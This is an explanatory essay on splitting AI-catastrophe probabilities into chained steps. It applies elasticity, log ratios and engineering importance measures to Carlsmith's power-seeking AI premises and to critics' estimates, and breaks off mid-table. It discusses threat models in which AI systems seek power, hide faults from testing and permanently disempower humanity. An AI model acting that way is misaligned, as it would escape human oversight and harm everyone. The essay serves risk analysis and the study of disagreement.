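# Which steps drive disagreement when an AI catastrophe probability is a product

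## How a catastrophe probability is built from steps

An AI catastrophe probability is someone's estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to kill all humans or permanently take control of their future. There are no past cases to calculate it from, so it can only express a degree of belief. A person who answers 5% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of twenty. Some people choose a figure directly. Others break the story into events that would all have to happen, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Breaking the story up gives critics more to examine, because two people whose totals are 5% and 0.5% can compare their estimates for each event and find where they differ.

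Each event in such an argument is called a step, or premise. A chain is a set of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to follow. P, written alone, is the probability of catastrophe that the chain gives.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The probabilities in a chain are conditional: each one assumes that certain other events have already happened. P(B given A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A happens, and its definition is a fraction:

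P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The denominator covers all the cases in which A happens, and the numerator covers those among them in which B happens as well. (The definition needs P(A) to be above zero.) Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and repeating the move with a third event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

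Suppose heavy rain falls on 10% of days in some valley, the river floods on 30% of the days with heavy rain, and the bridge closes on half of the days with both heavy rain and a flood. All three events happen on 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 1.5% of days.

The multiplication is correct even though rain and floods are connected, because the 30% is the probability of a flood given heavy rain and so already includes the connection. Multiplying unconditional probabilities is correct only when the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If the river floods on 4% of all days, multiplying 10% by 4% gives 0.4% for rain and flood together, when the true figure is 3%. The chain rule works with the events in either order, provided that the conditions change to match. Starting with the flood means multiplying 4% by the 75% probability that heavy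 rain fell on a day when the river flooded, which again gives 3%.

Anyone estimating a step in the chain must therefore assume that all the earlier steps have happened, even if they think those steps very unlikely. The estimate for the sixth step, for example, assumes that the previous five have occurred. Answering the unconditional question ("how likely is this, all things considered?") instead puts the wrong number into the product.

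### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a complete chain of this kind. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to examine the specific worry that by 2070 people will build AI systems that seek power over humans, lose control of them, and never regain it. The reasoning is that money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any ambitious objective, so a capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to acquire them and to resist attempts to take them back.

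Carlsmith's steps concern what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. The table below lists the six steps, each conditional on all the earlier ones, with the probabilities he gave in April 2021. The last column, which is not in the original, gives the product of the probabilities up to that row.

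| Step (by 2070) | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
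| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The intermediate products are also probabilities. In April 2021 he thought it slightly more likely than not that by 2070 APS systems would be feasible and there would be strong reasons to build them. He gave roughly a one in seven chance that, by then, systems seeking power would also have caused a trillion dollars of damage.

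He based the 65% for the first step on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's investigations at the time, and he invited readers with other forecasts to use their own number. For the second step, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people want AI to perform. He gave a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems, none of them an APS system, would do these tasks instead.

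Carlsmith found step 3 harder to judge and gave it a probability of 40%. Machine learning developers in 2021 searched for systems that scored well on measurable behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives those systems acquired. He expected that this method would make it very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But for this step, a system need only behave acceptably in the situations it actually meets, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before deployment, unless they were actively hiding their faults, and he was unsure how common such deception would be.

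Step 4 shows how conditioning on earlier steps can raise a probability. A trillion dollars of damage from misbehaving AI would be an extreme event, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He still gave it 65%, because if the second and third steps hold, people are probably already building systems that would seek power and are tempted to use them. Many actors with very different levels of caution would face that temptation, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. He weighed these concerns against the warnings that smaller failures would provide, the limits on what the systems could do, and everyone's strong interest in avoiding mistakes on that scale.

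A trillion dollars of damage is still far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith lists several obstacles in between. A system may need more computing power than it can obtain, as well as human labour and laboratories and factories that are hard to hide, and people who have noticed the problem would be trying to stop it. A serious incident could also lead to recalls, regulation or outright bans. But he thought a world that had let things go so far would already be in a dire position, and he put the fifth step, from that level of damage to the end of human control, at 40%.

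The last step is included because disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Someone could believe that the AI systems in charge would create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same values. Carlsmith found this unpersuasive and gave the step a probability of 95%, but admitted that he had not thought about it much.

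He warned that the figures should be held "very lightly", since the premises are too loosely worded for a formal forecast. When he tried low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises were false. He would have added a percentage point or two to the total to allow for this.

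In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the steps, so it doesn't show which of them changed. Raising the third step from 40% to 78% would take the product from 5.1% to 10% if the other steps stayed the same, and would mean he had reversed his view of how hard it is to build safe systems. He could also have reached 10% by becoming slightly more pessimistic about each of the first five steps. Raising each by about a seventh would be enough, which turns 65% into 74%, 80% into 91% and 40% into 46%.

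Carlsmith (2025) gives a more recent estimate in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a November 2025 post about his move to the company that develops the Claude models. He puts the probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species at "double-digit". This is consistent with the 2022 revision, but it is a different quantity because it has no end date, whereas the earlier estimates stop at 2070. Carlsmith also does not divide it into steps. The six figures from April 2021 are precise enough to calculate with, but they should not be read as his present opinion.

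### Ratios and logarithms

Reviewers of the report and a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, later gave their own probabilities for the same six steps. Subtracting one person's probability for a step from another's is a poor way to measure how far apart they are, because each person's probabilities will be multiplied across the steps.

If two people disagree about one step and agree on the rest, their final probabilities differ by the same ratio as their estimates for that step. Estimates of 40% and 5% are 35 percentage points apart, and so are estimates of 95% and 60%, but the first pair differs by a factor of 8 and the second by a factor of only about 1.6. If Carlsmith's fifth step falls from 40% to 5% and the other steps stay the same, P falls from 5.1% to 0.6%, a reduction of seven eighths. If his sixth step falls from 95% to 60% instead,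 P falls from 5.1% to 3.2%, a reduction of little more than a third.

Ratios, however, are awkward for measuring how much of a disagreement comes from each step, because they multiply rather than add. Taking their natural logarithms (written ln) solves this, since logarithms turn products into sums and therefore ratios into differences.

ln(a × b) = ln a + ln b

ln(a / b) = ln a − ln b

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a step that is certain to happen adds nothing to the sum. The logarithm of any number between 0 and 1 is negative, and the less likely a step is, the further its logarithm is below zero. The logarithms of Carlsmith's six figures are, in order, −0.43, −0.22, −0.92, −0.43, −0.92 and −0.05. They add up to −2.97, which is the logarithm of 5.1%.

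On this scale, equal ratios are equal distances. The distance from 80% to 40% is 0.69, the same as from 10% to 5%, because each is a halving. Of the two pairs of people who were both 35 points apart, the pair at 40% and 5% are now ln 8, or 2.08, apart, and the pair at 95% and 60% are 0.46 apart, so the first disagreement is about four and a half times as large as the second. This distance is called the log ratio of the two estimates, and it is found by dividing one estimate by the other and taking the logarithm of the result.

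Cutting the probability of any step by a tenth cuts P by a tenth, whether the step began at 95% or at 5%. Because logarithms turn the product into a sum, the log ratio between two people's values of P equals the sum of their log ratios on the individual steps. So when two people accept the same chain but reach very different values of P, the disagreement should come mainly from the steps where their numbers differ by the largest ratio, which need not be the steps where they differ by the most percentage points.

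## Why every step has the same elasticity

In economics, the elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage change in the first when the second rises by 1%. If a bakery raises its prices by 1% and sells 2% fewer loaves, the elasticity of its sales with respect to price is −2. A step's elasticity is the percentage change in P when that step's probability rises by 1% and the other steps' probabilities stay the same. In a chain, every step has an elasticity of exactly 1.

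The proof takes two lines. Call the probabilities of the steps p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

If one term in the second line goes up by some amount and the others stay the same, the total goes up by that amount too. In the notation of calculus, for any step i,

∂ln P / ∂ln pᵢ = 1

where ∂ marks a rate of change with all the other inputs fixed. This rate is the elasticity, because a small change in the logarithm of a number is almost the same as the proportional change in the number itself. Going from 40% to 40.4%, a rise of one per cent, adds 0.00995 to the logarithm. The answer is 1 for every i, so it makes no difference how likely a step is or where it comes in the chain.

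Elasticities usually describe small changes only. The bakery that lost 2% of its sales when prices rose by 1% would not necessarily lose all of them when prices rose by half. Products are simpler. If someone multiplies one step by any number k, the k comes out as a common factor:

p₁ × … × (k × pᵢ) × … × pₙ = k × P

Halving a step therefore halves P. In Carlsmith's chain, halving the sixth step (95%) takes P from 5.14% to 2.57%, and halving the third (40%) does the same. The only restriction is that no step can be raised above 100%.

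The calculation holds the other steps fixed, but a person who changes their mind may change more than one. Someone who comes to believe that AI systems are good at hiding their faults might raise both the third step, on how hard safe systems are to build, and the fourth, on whether unsafe ones do serious damage. If each rises by 10% of its value, P rises by 21%, because the new belief affects P through both steps, each of which still has an elasticity of 1.

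### Changes in percentage points

People often talk about changing a probability by so many percentage points, and on that scale the steps are no longer equal. The ordinary derivative of P with respect to a step is

∂P / ∂pᵢ = P / pᵢ

which is the product of all the other steps' probabilities. P is the same for every step, so the derivative is largest where pᵢ is smallest. The table below compares two changes to each of Carlsmith's steps, one of a fixed number of points and one of a fixed proportion. The calculations are new, but the probabilities are his from April 2021.

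| Step | Probability | Points added to P by raising the step ten points | Points taken off P by cutting the step by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 1.28 | 0.51 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 1.28 | 0.51 |
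| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.54 (only five points are available, adding 0.27) | 0.51 |

Adding ten percentage points to a 40% step raises P by a quarter, twice the effect of adding them to the 80% step, because ten points are a quarter of 40% but an eighth of 80%. The derivative of P with respect to pᵢ is P / pᵢ. Multiplying it by pᵢ / P gives the elasticity, which is (P / pᵢ) × (pᵢ / P) = 1 for every step.

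Both columns are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A government that can fund only one of two safety programmes should use the derivative. If one programme is expected to take ten percentage points off Carlsmith's fifth step and the other ten points off his second, the derivative shows that the first would reduce the risk by twice as much. Proportional changes are the natural unit for explaining why two people's totals differ by a factor of ten.

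### Importance measures in engineering

Reliability engineers face the same choice when they decide which parts of a machine or a power station deserve the most attention. A series system works only if all its components work. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability (the probability that it works) is the product of theirs. A chain has the same form, with catastrophe corresponding to the system working. Its steps don't need to be independent, because each step's probability is conditional on the steps before it.

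In 1969 the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed measuring a component's importance by the derivative of the system's reliability with respect to that component's reliability. Rausand's lecture slides, *Component Importance*, apply this to a series system of two components. The system's reliability is p₁ × p₂, so the Birnbaum importance of the first component is p₂ and that of the second is p₁. The less reliable component is therefore more important, and Rausand concludes that engineers should improve the weakest component. If the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the system works 54% of the time. Adding 0.1 to the weaker component raises this to 63%, while adding 0.1 to the stronger one raises it to only 60%.

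The slides also cover risk achievement worth, which compares the system's probability of failure if a component has definitely failed with the system's current probability of failure. All the components of a series system score the same on this measure, because the failure of any one stops the whole system. The equivalent for a chain is proving that a step cannot happen, which takes P to zero for any step, even one that everybody had put at 95%.

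A component's own reliability has no effect on its Birnbaum importance. For Carlsmith's third step, that importance is 12.8%, the product of the other five steps, and it would still be 12.8% if he had given the third step 4% instead of 40%. Criticality importance accounts for the component's own probability by multiplying the Birnbaum figure by it and dividing by the probability for the whole system. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, points out that economists call this quantity elasticity. He also gives a practical reason to prefer it in some models. Risk models of nuclear plants mix probabilities, which have no units, with frequencies such as pipe breaks per year. Derivatives with respect to inputs in different units are not comparable, but proportional changes are. Carlsmith's steps are all probabilities, so this reason does not apply to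 his chain.

Five years earlier, Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, had introduced a measure that makes the choice explicit. The differential importance measure, or DIM, is the share of a total change in risk that comes from one input. In the notation used for chains it is

DIMᵢ = (∂P/∂pᵢ × dpᵢ) / Σⱼ (∂P/∂pⱼ × dpⱼ)

Here dpᵢ is a small change in step i. The numerator is the change in P it causes, and the denominator is the sum of the changes in P from all the steps. The shares sum to 1, and the share of a group of steps is the sum of its members' shares.

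Calculating a DIM requires first deciding how much each input changes. If all the inputs change by the same amount, the DIM ranks them as Birnbaum importance does, and if they all change by the same proportion, it ranks them as elasticity does. For Carlsmith's chain, equal changes in percentage points give each of the two 40% steps a share of 24%, each of the 65% steps 15%, the 80% step 12% and the 95% step 10%. Equal proportional changes give every step one sixth. The two 40% steps together therefore account for almost half of the change in P on the first assumption and a third on the second.

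In more complicated systems, the two assumptions can produce nearly opposite rankings. Borgonovo's 2006 paper compares them for twenty events from a published risk model of a nuclear plant. The event that ranks first under equal proportional changes ranks seventh under equal absolute changes, and the fifteenth moves to first. The correlation between the two rankings, with extra weight on the top places, is −0.32. Borgonovo had to invent the events' probabilities because the published model did not list them, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

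The DIM adds up effects calculated one input at a time, which is accurate only while the changes are small. Raising one of Carlsmith's 40% steps to 50% adds 1.28 points to P. Raising both adds 2.89 points, more than the 2.57 obtained by summing the separate effects, because each increase makes the other more effective. Engineers measure this interaction with a second derivative called joint reliability importance. *Reliability Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2022) describes it as the change in one component's Birnbaum importance when another component changes. For these two steps, it accounts for the extra 0.32 points. Logarithms remove the need for this correction. Each rise from 40% to 50% adds 0.223 to ln P, and the two together add exactly twice as much, or 0.446.

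### Possible changes and actual differences

An elasticity of 1 describes how a change in a step affects P, not how far apart people's estimates of that step are. Suppose two critics each accept five of Carlsmith's six figures. One lowers the first step from 65% to 13% because he expects advanced AI to take much longer. The other lowers the fourth step from 65% to 13% because she expects people to catch dangerous systems early. Both arrive at a P of about 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's. The elasticities are the same in both cases, so only the critics' own estimates show that one disagrees with Carlsmith about the pace of technology and the other about safety practice.

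Population biologists make a similar distinction when they study how an animal population's growth rate depends on its vital rates, such as the rates of survival and reproduction. Caswell (2000), in *Prospective and retrospective perturbation analyses*, separates prospective from retrospective analysis. A prospective analysis predicts how the growth rate would change if a vital rate changed by a specified amount. Elasticity is a prospective measure, so it doesn't depend on how much the vital rates have varied in the past. A retrospective analysis divides observed differences in growth among the differences in vital rates that accompanied them, and its results apply only to the pattern of variation in those observations.

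The two can point to different vital rates. Suppose a turtle population's growth would respond strongly to a change in adult survival and weakly to a change in egg survival. If adult survival has stayed almost constant for decades while egg survival has varied with the weather, most of the observed variation in growth may come from egg survival. A conservation programme might still do more good by protecting adults. Caswell therefore warns against using retrospective analysis to choose conservation targets, and compares this to judging a medical treatment by the heritability of the disease. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences. Glasses would correct short sight even if it were highly heritable.

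Which steps drive a disagreement is a retrospective question, because the estimates already exist and the task is to divide the difference between them among the steps. The answer depends on whose estimates are compared, and it could change completely with another pair of people, even though every elasticity would still be 1. Caswell's warning also applies. If two people both give a step 95%, that step contributes nothing to their disagreement, but evidence that halved that probability would halve P for both of them. A step on which everyone agrees may be a good place to look for a way to reduce the risk, or for a shared mistake.

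The population biologists Mills, Doak and Wisdom (2001) call the distinction "at best artificial" in *Elasticity Analysis for Conservation Decision Making*. They agree that past variation may be a poor guide to the future, but argue that the estimates of average vital rates used in prospective analysis are just as unreliable. They would rather researchers state whether an analysis includes variation, where the estimates come from, and why they expect the vital rates to change.

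This objection matters for population models because their elasticities depend on the estimated vital rates. Mills and his colleagues report that realistic variation in the average rates can change both the size and the ranking of the elasticities. In a single chain, every elasticity is 1 whatever the probabilities are, so the objection wouldn't apply even if Carlsmith were wrong about all six steps. The ordinary derivative does depend on the probabilities. If he had put the third step at 78% instead of 40%, that step would have dropped from joint first to fourth when ranked by derivative.

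Mills and colleagues do agree with Caswell that elasticities don't measure "how much different rates change". They accept the mathematics, but for this reason they object to the common practice of ranking vital rates by elasticity alone. Conservationists rarely have reliable data on that variation, especially for endangered species, but anyone comparing two published sets of step probabilities can see the differences directly.

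### Is the result trivial?

Equal elasticity follows from multiplication alone. The volume of a box, for example, has an elasticity of 1 with respect to its length, width and height. The derivation uses no evidence about AI, so it would work equally well for a chain of steps leading to a flooded bridge.

Equal elasticity is still useful because it counters some arguments about which step matters most. Halving the last step reduces P just as much as halving the first, and P falls to zero if any step is impossible, so the first step is not the most important merely because the others depend on it. Later steps don't gain extra influence from being closer to the catastrophe, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. The least likely step has the largest effect on P when the steps change by equal percentage points, but every step has the same effect when the changes are equal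 in proportion.

All three arguments look for the most important step in the structure of the chain, but for proportional changes that structure gives no reason to prefer one step to another. This holds for a single chain. When a catastrophe can happen by several routes, a step that belongs to only some of them can have a lower elasticity than one they all share. Anyone who singles out the fifth step as the source of a disagreement therefore has to point to the estimates themselves. Singling it out for research requires a different reason, perhaps that the evidence for it is unusually poor or that new evidence would be easy to get.

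## Why steps near certainty carry little disagreement

Two people who are both nearly certain of a step cannot differ by much in proportion, because no probability exceeds 100%. Equal elasticity does not account for this limit. Doubling Carlsmith's third step from 40% to 80% would double P, but his sixth step cannot double because it is already at 95%.

### The limit on the ratio

Suppose two people both put a step at q or above. Call the higher estimate a and the lower one b. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least q,

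a / b ≤ 1 / q

If two people both give a step at least 90%, the ratio of their probabilities for it is at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. Even if one is certain of the step and the other gives it exactly 90%, the step makes one person's P only 11% larger than the other's. The limit is 1.05 for a step that both put at 95% or more, 1.25 at 80% and 2 at 50%.

A large disagreement about a step therefore requires at least one low estimate. If one person's estimate a is r times another's estimate b, then b is at most 1/r, because a can't exceed 1. Two people can differ by a factor of 10 on a step only if one of them puts it at 10% or below, and by a factor of 100 only if one of them puts it at 1% or below. The higher estimate doesn't have to be near certainty, since 20% and 2% also differ by a factor of 10.

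In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. According to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, a factor of 167 lower. If the groups used the same chain of steps and disagreed about only one, the skeptics would have to put that step's probability at 0.6% or below.

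But the same gap could come from several steps without anyone giving a very low figure. With invented estimates of about 76% from the concerned group and 33% from the sceptics on each of six steps, the products would be close to 20% and 0.12%. If no step has a tiny estimate, the gap must be spread over several steps. When two products of n steps differ by a factor of R, the two sides must differ by at least the nth root of R on at least one step. For six steps and a 167-fold gap, that root is 2.35, so at least one estimate must be 43% or lower, because no probability can exceed 100%.

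Small differences also build up. If one person is certain of ten steps and another puts each at 90%, those steps make their values of P differ by a factor of 2.9, although each contributes a factor of only 1.11. For m steps that both people put at q or above, the combined factor is at most (1/q)^m. In a long argument, steps that look too minor to discuss can therefore produce a real disagreement, especially if one person is reluctant to write 99% for anything.

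### How much each step could raise P

A step's maximum upward factor is the most that raising its probability, with the others held fixed, can multiply P. It equals 1 divided by the step's probability. The table gives this factor for each of Carlsmith's April 2021 figures, and the P that would result if he had been certain of the step. The calculations are new.

| Step | Probability | Maximum upward factor | P if the step were certain | Share of the distance from certainty |
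|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 1.25 | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 2.50 | 12.8% | 30.9% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 2.50 | 12.8% | 30.9% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 | 5.4% | 1.7% |

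The shares in the last column come from logarithms. On that scale a chain of certain steps stands at zero and Carlsmith's stands at −2.97, so each step's share of the distance between them is

ln pᵢ / ln P

Information theorists call −ln p the surprisal of an event, because it grows as the event becomes less likely. The two 40% steps in Carlsmith's estimate each account for 31% of the total surprisal, and the 95% step for less than 2%. Most of the surprise in his catastrophe would therefore come from learning that safe systems had proved much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that people had failed to contain the unsafe ones.

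The factors also limit how Carlsmith could have reached the figure above 10% that he reported in May 2022. Going from 5.1% to 10% means multiplying P by 1.95, and only the third and fifth steps have a maximum upward factor that large. If he changed only one step's probability, it must have been one of those two. Raising both of the first two steps to 100% would have brought P only to 9.9%.

Someone who accepts the chain but puts P at 50% has to disagree with even more of Carlsmith's 2021 figures. Raising both 40% steps to 100% gives a product of 32%, and raising one of the 65% steps to 100% as well gives 49.4%. So this person must assign a higher probability than Carlsmith did to at least four of the six steps.

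When each step is the failure of a safety barrier, the maximum upward factor is the same as what engineers call risk achievement worth. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined this measure in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, to show which safety features matter most for keeping risk at its present level. If an accident happens only when several barriers all fail, a barrier that fails one time in a hundred has a risk achievement worth of 100, because losing it would make the accident a hundred times as likely. Losing a barrier that already fails 95 times in a hundred would raise the risk by only 5%.

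Carlsmith's sixth step is the probability that a world run by AI systems would turn out badly once humans had lost control of it. He put this at 95%, so raising it to 100% would increase his total by only about a twentieth.

### How evidence moves a step

When people disagree about a step, the same evidence changes P much less if the step is near certainty. This is easiest to see with odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

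An observation that is three times as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false triples the odds of the hypothesis, whatever they were before. The statistician I. J. Good, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, credits Alan Turing with naming this multiplier the "factor in favour" of the hypothesis. Good calls its logarithm the weight of evidence. When two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, whether the hypothesis is true or false, their factors multiply and their weights add. Equal distances on the log-odds scale therefore represent equal amounts of evidence.

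Suppose new evidence favours a step by three to one. If the step began at 95%, its odds go from 19 to 57, its probability goes to 98.3%, and P rises by a factor of 1.03. If it began at 5%, its odds go from 1 in 19 to 3 in 19, its probability goes to 13.6%, and P rises by a factor of 2.7. In general, evidence that multiplies the odds by k multiplies the probability by

k / (1 + (k − 1) × p)

This is close to k when p is near zero and close to 1 when p is near one. For small amounts of evidence, calculus gives a simpler rule. Write L for the log-odds:

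L = ln p − ln(1 − p)

dL / dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p × (1 − p))

d ln p / dp = 1/p

Dividing the third line by the second gives

d ln p / dL = 1 − p

When evidence raises a step's odds by a small percentage, the step's probability rises by about that percentage times the probability that the step fails. Evidence that raises the odds by 1% therefore raises a 95% step by about 0.05% of its value and a 5% step by about 0.95%, which is nineteen times as much. Because P is the product of the steps, it changes by the same percentage as the step does. The same evidence would raise P by about 0.60% if it applied to one of Carlsmith's 40% steps, and by about 0.20% if it applied to his 80% step.

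Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from a website of mathematical explanations, describes a hypothesis that starts at 50% and receives five independent pieces of evidence, each favouring it by two to one. The table below adds the case where the five pieces count against the hypothesis instead. It also shows the factor by which each new piece would multiply P if the hypothesis were a step in a chain.

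| Pieces of evidence | Probability, evidence in favour | Effect of the latest piece on P | Probability, evidence against | Effect of the latest piece on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 50% | |
| 1 | 66.7% | × 1.33 | 33.3% | × 0.67 |
| 2 | 80.0% | × 1.20 | 20.0% | × 0.60 |
| 3 | 88.9% | × 1.11 | 11.1% | × 0.56 |
| 4 | 94.1% | × 1.06 | 5.9% | × 0.53 |
| 5 | 97.0% | × 1.03 | 3.0% | × 0.52 |

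All ten pieces of evidence have the same weight. The five in favour together nearly double P, and no amount of further evidence in favour could raise it above twice its original value. The five against divide P by 16.5, and each further piece against would cut it almost in half again.

Two people can therefore disagree strongly about the evidence for a step without disagreeing much about P. Suppose one puts the step at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the other puts it at 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1. Moving the first person to the second's view would take evidence favoring the step by 111 to 1, yet the step makes their values of P differ by only 11%.

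### When only one person is near certain

Other people may accept a low step in someone's chain and dispute a high one, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in his review of Carlsmith's report. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted three of the six figures, including the 40% for the third step. That step ties for the largest maximum upward factor in the chain, but it adds nothing to the gap between their estimates because they agree on it.

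He disagreed about the other three. He lowered the first step from 65% to 25% (dividing P by 2.6), the fifth from 40% to 20% (dividing it by 2) and the sixth from 95% to 50% (dividing it by 1.9). His product is 0.5%, about a tenth of Carlsmith's. The sixth step accounts for less than 2% of Carlsmith's distance from certainty, but changing it lowered the total almost as much as changing the fifth.

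This can happen because a probability can't exceed 100% but can be reduced by any factor. Someone more confident than Carlsmith about the sixth step can raise his 95% by a factor of at most about 1.05, while someone less confident can lower it to 50%, 5% or 0.05%, which reduces P in proportion.

The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith on the sixth step, as they did on the others. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their combined estimate in May 2023 was 40%, lower than his 95% by a factor of 2.4. But when 21 superforecasters first worked through the questions separately in 2022, nine put the sixth step at 95% or higher and eight put it at 20% or lower. The highest answer, 100%, was 1.05 times Carlsmith's figure, and the lowest, 0.1%, was smaller than his by a factor of 950.

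A step can be set aside as a source of disagreement only if both people consider it nearly certain, because the 1/q limit applies only then. If one person gives a step 95%, the other's estimate can't be much higher, but it could be any amount lower.

Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for his 50%. First, he thought people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible goals and would probably win. So if the earlier steps happened and AI systems did take over, he argued, it would more likely be because their goals were only slightly wrong and nobody minded enough to stop them. He imagined a system that pursued economic growth sensibly but neglected opera, and compared its victory to that of a political party one dislikes. Second, he thought AI systems might have better values than humans. Evolution is a crude process but still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so he saw no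 strong reason to expect worse from AI training.

In his replies in the review, Carlsmith rejected both. He expected that in most cases where the first five steps hold, people would badly want to stop the takeover but be unable to. He also doubted that slightly wrong goals would produce a tolerable future, because a powerful system pursuing economic growth to the extreme would break the link between growth and human welfare. As for better values, he thought a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would not end up with anything like human morality.

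Aschenbrenner's first reason depends on his view of the fifth step. If dangerous systems are easy to stop, few takeovers happen and those that do are mild, which lowers the probabilities of both the fifth and sixth steps. If they are hard to stop, as Carlsmith believed, terrible systems would succeed too, and the argument for a mild takeover becomes much weaker. Evidence about how well people can contain misbehaving AI could therefore change Aschenbrenner's estimate for the sixth step, even though that step appears to be about the value of the future.

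His second reason may be harder to settle. Carlsmith's 2023 post describes the sixth step as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, which made him less willing to defer to the superforecasters about it. They earned their reputation on questions that events later answered, and no event would show whether a future controlled by AI systems was a catastrophe or an acceptable successor to human civilisation. This is a fair reason for Carlsmith to keep his own figure, but the step is just as important for explaining the disagreement, since a factor of 2.4 has the same effect on P whether people disagree about ethics or engineering.

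Value judgements are also easy to leave out of an argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. For 76% of the conclusions, the researchers had to infer at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Speakers left out 42.5% of evaluative premises, which judge something good or bad, and 39.7% of definitions, the two highest rates for any type of premise. These figures depend on how the researchers filled the gaps, and a conversation is looser than a written chain. But leaving a premise out of a chain has the same effect on the product as including it at 100%, and the other person may not share that certainty.

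Carlsmith avoided this problem by listing his value judgement as a step. If he had stopped after the fifth step and called the result a catastrophe, his probability would have been 5.4%. A critic who gave the missing step 40% could then have accepted all five of his figures and still put the risk at 2.2%, and the listed steps would not have shown why they disagreed.

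## Dividing the gap between two estimates

Two people who estimate the same chain can divide the gap between their totals exactly among its steps. Call one person's estimates a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, and the other's b₁ to bₙ. Their products are P_A and P_B. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the log ratio of the totals is the sum of the steps' log ratios:

ln(P_A / P_B) = Σ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

A step's log share is its log ratio divided by the total on the left, and the shares of all the steps add up to 100%.

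The identity is exact however far apart the two people's estimates are. Exchanging A and B reverses the sign of every term and of the total, so the shares stay the same. The order in which A adopts B's estimates doesn't matter either, because changing step i always moves ln P_A by ln(bᵢ / aᵢ). The two people must be estimating the same events under the same conditions, and neither can answer 0%, because zero has no logarithm.

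### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

The superforecasters who assessed the six steps in Carlsmith's report worked through Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Open Philanthropy supported their review with a $231,000 contract. They first worked alone, filling in almost the same survey as the report's other reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could work as a team and challenge each other's views. Other superforecasters added their own judgements there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

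The table compares those medians with Carlsmith's figures from April 2021. The last three columns are new calculations.

| Step | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Difference in points | Log ratio | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | −15 | −0.21 | −6% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | −10 | −0.12 | −4% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | −18 | −0.37 | −12% |
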